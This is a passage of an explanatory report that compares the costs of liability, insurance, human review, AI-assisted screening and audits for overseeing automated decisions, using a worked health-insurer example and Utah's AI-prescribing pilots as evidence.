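Insurers also share the main weakness of courts, because preventing harm saves them money only if the harm would have led to a payment. Suppose an expert recheck of 1,000 of the health insurer's files costs $20,000 and leads to a correction that prevents $1 million of harm to patients. If victims are paid as rarely as in the malpractice studies, the software maker's insurer would save about $11,000, which is less than the recheck costs. It would order the recheck only if victims recovered at least 2% of their losses, nearly twice the malpractice rate.

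## A worked comparison of the four regimes on one decision problem

Comparing oversight regimes for society as a whole means counting all of the harm, not only the part that somebody has to pay for, along with the false alarms and the cost of the oversight itself:

total cost = undetected errors × loss per error + false alarms × cost per false alarm + cost of oversight.

This formula leaves out damages because they move a loss from the patient to the insurer without changing its size. It includes legal costs in the cost of oversight.

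All the inputs are illustrative. The health insurer makes 100,000 decisions a year, and 2,000 are faulty. To keep the question of who pays simple, suppose all 2,000 are wrongful refusals that each do $5,000 of harm to a patient. When a handler stops a decision, a second look always finds the right answer. Stopping a sound decision costs the insurer $200 in staff time and late payment. The example leaves out the cost of correcting the faulty decisions that handlers stop, which is similar for both kinds of review.

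### Reading every file or only the flagged ones

With no oversight, the 2,000 errors cost $10 million. Under human review, handlers who cost $40 an hour read every file, spending about 22 minutes on each, or $15 per file. They catch 60% of faulty decisions and wrongly stop 3% of sound ones.

Under AI-assisted review, a screening model reads every file for $0.50. It flags 80% of the faulty decisions (1,600) and 8% of the sound ones (7,840). Handlers then read these 9,440 files at $15 each. They catch 70% of the faulty ones and still wrongly stop 3% of the sound ones. They catch a higher share than before because one flagged file in six is faulty, and people find faults more easily when faults are common.

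| | No oversight | Human review of every file | AI screening, then human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 0 | 1,200 | 1,120 |
| Errors missed | 2,000 | 800 | 880 |
| Loss from missed errors | $10,000,000 | $4,000,000 | $4,400,000 |
| False alarms | 0 | 2,940 | 235 |
| Cost of false alarms | $0 | $588,000 | $47,040 |
| Cost of screening and reading | $0 | $1,500,000 | $191,600 |
| Total | $10,000,000 | $6,088,000 | $4,638,640 |

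AI screening has the lowest total cost even though it misses 80 more errors than human review. It saves $1.85 million on reading and false alarms, or about $23,000 for each additional miss. If the average error did more than $23,000 of harm, human review of every file would be cheaper. A wrongly refused knee operation could easily do that much harm, so the insurer might have people read every refusal of major surgery and use the screen for everything else.

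The result also depends on the share of faulty decisions that the screen flags. If that share is s, the total cost of AI-assisted review in millions of dollars is about 10.21 − 6.97s. This equals the cost of human review when s is 59%, so a screen that flags a smaller share is worse than having people read everything. If the screen flags 80%, handlers have to catch at least 52% of the faulty files it sends them for AI-assisted review to cost no more than human review.

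A better claims system would change the comparison too. Human review of every file is worth its cost only if more than about 0.7% of decisions are faulty, while AI screening is worth its cost above 0.08%. Both thresholds assume that catch rates stay the same as faults become rarer, which probably overstates how many the handlers would catch. If the insurer's error rate fell from 2% to 0.2%, human review of every file would cost $2.5 million a year, while faulty decisions would cause $1 million of harm.

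### An annual audit

Suppose an auditor charges $300,000 and has a 60% chance of finding a fault, such as the misread clause on joint surgery, that causes half of all errors. The insurer repairs it halfway through the year and so prevents 500 errors, worth $2.5 million. The expected saving is 60% of that, or $1.5 million, and the total cost is

$10 million − $1.5 million + $0.3 million = $8.8 million.

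The audit pays for itself if the chance of finding the fault is above 12% ($300,000 ÷ $2.5 million).

At $8.8 million, the audit looks much worse than either kind of review, partly because the calculation stops at the end of the year. If the repair lasted through the next year, it would prevent another 1,000 errors, and the expected saving over the two years would be $4.5 million for the same fee. The insurer would lose the later savings if it replaced the model.

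Audits also do better when there are more decisions. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that government agencies can often reuse one evaluation of a system across many decisions, so oversight costs grow more slowly than the number of decisions. If the insurer made a million decisions a year and the auditor's fee stayed the same, a 1.2% chance of finding the fault would be enough, while the cost of reading every file would rise tenfold.

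### What lawsuits would lead the insurer to do

The total cost under liability depends on what the threat of lawsuits leads the insurer to do. Let q be the share of victims who sue and recover their full loss. Without oversight, the insurer expects to pay q × $10 million. With AI screening, it expects to pay q × $4.4 million in damages, plus $238,640 for reading and false alarms. It will therefore choose screening only if

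q × $5.6 million > $238,640,

which means that at least about 4.3% of victims must recover in full.

In the malpractice studies, only about one victim in 90 received any money. At that rate, screening would save the insurer about $62,000 a year in damages but cost nearly four times as much. The insurer would therefore do nothing, and the total would stay at $10 million plus legal costs. Courts could change this by awarding nearly four times the harm. The insurer would pay for the audit only if at least 20% of victims received money, and for human review of every file only if at least 35% did and it had no screen.

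Even 4.3% is optimistic, because a wrongful refusal saves the insurer the price of the treatment. Suppose the treatment costs $1,000 and the full compensation of $5,000 includes that amount. Each error then costs the insurer $5,000 × q but saves it $1,000, so the share of victims who must recover rises to 24%. If some errors were wrongful payments, the insurer would bear those losses itself and would want to catch them even if nobody sued. It might then buy a screen that checks only payments.

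### Combining regimes

Two regimes are substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. Audits and review are mostly substitutes in this example, because an auditor's discovery prevents some errors that handlers would have caught anyway.

| Combination | Expected misses | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Human review of every file, plus an audit | 680 | $5.79 million |
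| AI screening, plus an audit | 748 | $4.28 million |
| Human review of every file, then AI screening of the files that pass | 352 | $4.07 million |

Adding the audit to AI screening still saves $360,000, but the auditor's chance of finding the fault now has to be above 27%, instead of 12%, for the audit to be worthwhile. The audit is worth more if the screening model misreads the same clause as the claims model. If the screen flags 60% of the errors caused by that clause and all the other errors, it still flags 80% overall, but more of the errors from the clause get through and the audit saves $570,000 after its fee.

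The last combination in the table sends the screen's flags to a second handler. It is the cheapest of all if the second check's misses are independent of the first handler's, but it loses its advantage over AI screening alone if their correlation is above about 0.24. Gorbett and colleagues found correlations of 0.26 to 0.36 between the pairs of AI models they tested. At 0.36, the combination would cost $4.94 million. A person and a model may share fewer mistakes than two models do, but the insurer should measure this before paying people to read everything.

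Audits and liability can reinforce each other. Suppose the law required the insurer to tell patients about any fault an auditor found, and half of the 500 patients harmed before the repair then won full compensation. With a 60% chance of discovery, the insurer would expect to pay them $750,000. AI screening would cut this to $330,000, saving much more than it costs. So the audit would lead the insurer to adopt screening even if few patients would sue without being told. The same rule would also give the insurer a much stronger incentive to hire an auditor who finds nothing, so it would work only if somebody else chose the auditor.

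A legal requirement to use AI screening would also work when too few victims sue for liability to be effective, but the insurer could still do the screening badly. For example, doubling the time handlers spend on flagged files would cost $141,600. If it raised their catch rate from 70% to 80%, it would prevent $800,000 of harm, but the insurer would do it only if at least 18% of victims recovered damages. Regulators could set a minimum catch rate, tested with planted files, instead of a minimum review time.

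### Replacing the invented numbers with measured ones

Nobody has measured all these inputs at one company. The closest figures are those in earlier sections on radiologists, software testers, AI models, pollution auditors and malpractice victims, so they can only suggest which rankings could easily change.

| Ranking | What it requires | Measured elsewhere | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI screening beats no oversight | Screen and handlers together catch over 2.4% of errors | About 11%, with handlers as careless as the coding testers | Yes |
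| Human review of every file beats no oversight | Handlers catch over 21% | 14% for the coding testers, 70% for radiologists at work | Not always |
| AI screening beats human review of every file | The screen flags over 59% of errors | 51% to 59%, for a model that misses 20% of faults and shares mistakes with the first | Not always |
| An audit beats no oversight | Over 12% chance of a reported fault | 21% to 52%, if auditors hide faults as often as in Gujarat | Yes |
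| An audit improves on AI screening alone | Over 27% chance of a reported fault | The same | Only with honest auditors |
| Liability alone leads to AI screening | Over 4.3% of victims recover | About 1% | No |

The third row is the most worrying for an insurer that wants to rely on AI. If the screen flagged only 51% of the errors, the total would be $6.6 million, more than the cost of having people read every file. A vendor's accuracy figure can't establish how many errors the screen would flag, so the insurer has to test it on errors its own system has made.

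The illustrative 3% false-alarm rate also understates how much false alarms matter. If handlers were as accurate as the radiologists at work, who raised false alarms on 20% of healthy cases, human review would cost $8.4 million.

The share of files a screen flags is also very uncertain. It ranged from 0.9% to 41% in Yorke's experiment. If the insurer's screen flagged 41,000 files and those files still contained 80% of the errors, the total would rise to $5.3 million, which is less than the total for human review of every file. If it flagged only 900, the total would be at least $6.9 million, even if all 900 were faulty. An insurer unsure where to set the threshold should therefore start by flagging too many files rather than too few.

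Chatrath and colleagues propose a sensible procedure for choosing the threshold. They find the cheapest review policy that meets a reliability target, freeze it, and test it on cases not used to choose it. Without that test, a threshold may look good only because it happened to fit the files used to pick it.

### Loosening review as evidence builds up

The insurer can also start by reviewing everything and cut back as its system proves reliable. Utah is trying this with AI that prescribes medicine, under a programme that waives some state rules so that companies can test new products.

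One of the companies, Nolla Health, uses AI to prescribe creams and other topical acne treatments in a one-year pilot that ends in October 2027. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system prescribes on its own and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors check a sample every week.

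If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after 100 cases without an error, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, by the usual 95% standard. After 500, it could be as high as 0.6%. Ruling out a harm that affects one patient in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without that harm.

These limits assume that the reviewer notices every error. If reviewers catch only 60%, as in the insurance example, a clean record of 100 cases is compatible with an error rate of up to 5%, and a clean record of 500 cases with a rate of up to 1%. The insurer should stop reading every file when its error rate is below 0.7%. To show that the rate is this low, it would need about 430 decisions in a row with no errors found if an infallible expert checked them, or about 710 if ordinary handlers did. If the true error rate were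 2%, it would almost never see a clean run that long.

Some disagreements will occur, so a rule for loosening review must set an acceptable number. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in earlier use. Four disagreements in the first 100 cases would be compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 9%.

Utah set explicit limits for another company, Legion, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce says a doctor reviews the first 250 requests in advance and must agree with more than 98% of the AI's decisions. Doctors review the next 1,000 afterwards and must agree with more than 99%. The company then moves to monthly random samples.

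The first of these tests is weak. If doctors disagreed with a system 2% of the time, it would still have a 44% chance of passing. It would have only about a 0.5% chance of passing the second test, but by then pharmacies could already have received about 20 renewals that a doctor would have refused. Reviewing more cases in advance would prevent this, but it would take more of doctors' time and slow renewals for everyone else.

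### Agreement with doctors is not accuracy

Doctronic has the longest record so far. Its AI has handled requests to renew about 190 common medicines since January 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's own doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI passed the other 28% to a doctor, for reasons such as needing new lab work, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*.

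The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another, so the 9% disagreement rate is no higher than the rate between doctors. Agreement between doctors is the right baseline, and it makes Legion's limits look odd. If two doctors agree on only about 91% of renewals, an ordinary doctor would fail a 98% test. Psychiatric renewals may be easier to agree on, but the state would need to measure how often doctors agree on them before it could interpret the 98% figure.

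Agreement can also come from shared mistakes. The American College of Physicians told the board that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use without a doctor. Automation bias can inflate those rates, and a reviewer given only the AI's inputs can't notice what is missing from them. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) quotes an article in which medical researchers point out that public documents don't show that Doctronic's system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. Some of the medicines on its list require blood tests to be used safely.

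Utah's AI office examined whether Doctronic should have to use patients' existing health records. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the pilot with routine renewals across the American health system, where doctors' information may also be incomplete. This comparison avoids the nirvana fallacy, but it doesn't show how often a doctor with the full record would have refused a renewal. An expert could find out by checking a random sample of renewals against the full records.

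The results have to include how serious the errors are. Utah's AI office says in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The company's analyses rated the disagreements as no more than a "minor-to-moderate risk". Nonalgorithmic describes later data covering 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and there was a safety concern. Those 13 are 0.6% of 2,317 but 2.2% of 600, so the rate depends heavily on how many renewals the doctors reviewed.

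The state has at least been cautious about moving to the next stage. In April 2026, 11 of the licensing board's 14 members asked it to suspend the pilot. It declined, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that it would loosen review only after the AI had shown consistent safety in the previous stage, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

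Once review has loosened, small samples are slow to reveal a problem. If doctors checked 20 prescriptions a week, they would wait about nine weeks on average to see the first error at an error rate of 0.6%, and about two weeks at 3%. A new version of the model also makes the old record less informative. Caputo proposes a rule for government agencies that specifies when a change to a model is large enough to require a new legal process. The insurer could use a similar rule to decide when to resume reviewing every file.

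### When expected cost is a poor guide

The formula multiplies missed errors by an average loss, which can obscure the effect of a few very large losses. Suppose 20 of the insurer's 2,000 errors each do $300,000 of harm to a patient with a rare disease, accounting for $6 million of the $10 million. If the screen flags 80% of all errors but none of those 20, AI screening costs about $8 million, compared with $6.1 million for human review that catches 60% of both kinds of error. Human review is now cheaper than AI screening, even though the screen's overall catch rate hasn't changed.

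With enough data, the insurer can correct this by counting severe errors separately, but there are no such data for catastrophes. Suppose a very capable AI model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster, which adds $1 million to its expected annual cost. If the chance is really 1 in 1,000, it adds $10 million. The insurer can't learn from experience in time which figure is right, because even the more dangerous model would have a 99% chance of going ten years without a disaster. The expected cost of such a model therefore depends mostly on someone's guess.

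Chatrath and colleagues account for severe failures by choosing the cheapest policy that stays within a limit on risk. For example, an organisation could require that the average loss in the worst 1% of cases stay below some amount. This limit is useful when failures vary in severity but have all happened before. It doesn't measure how likely an unprecedented disaster is. When such a disaster is the concern, it makes more sense to restrict what the system can do, or to require safeguards before release, than to rely on a precise-looking total.

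The formula also counts an error the same whether or not someone can undo it. Daily review after the fact is reasonable for acne creams, since a doctor can usually stop a wrong one before it does much damage. Nolla's system can choose only from preapproved treatments, and it can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne, which limits the harm further. If the insurer refuses urgent surgery, a review the next day may be too late. The insurer should hold such refusals until a person has read them, even if reviewing the average refusal isn't worth the cost.

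The formula also doesn't account for who bears the loss. Moving from human review of every file to AI screening reduces the total by $1.45 million. The insurer gains $1.85 million, and 80 more patients a year lose $5,000 each. The insurer could compensate those patients and still gain, but it can't identify them because nobody caught the errors in their files. It could instead spend part of its gain on making appeals easier, which would help the patients who suspect an error.

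Contracts can also shift losses. A cap on damages weakens a company's reason to prevent errors, even though the harm from each error stays the same. The researchers quoted by Nonalgorithmic report that Doctronic's terms of service cap damages and require individual arbitration, though the company carries malpractice insurance and the state's agreement preserves patients' legal remedies. The state has since listed changes to the terms among its improvements to the pilot. Its later contract with Nolla, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company from using its terms with users to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. The contract also provides for outside auditors vetted by the state.
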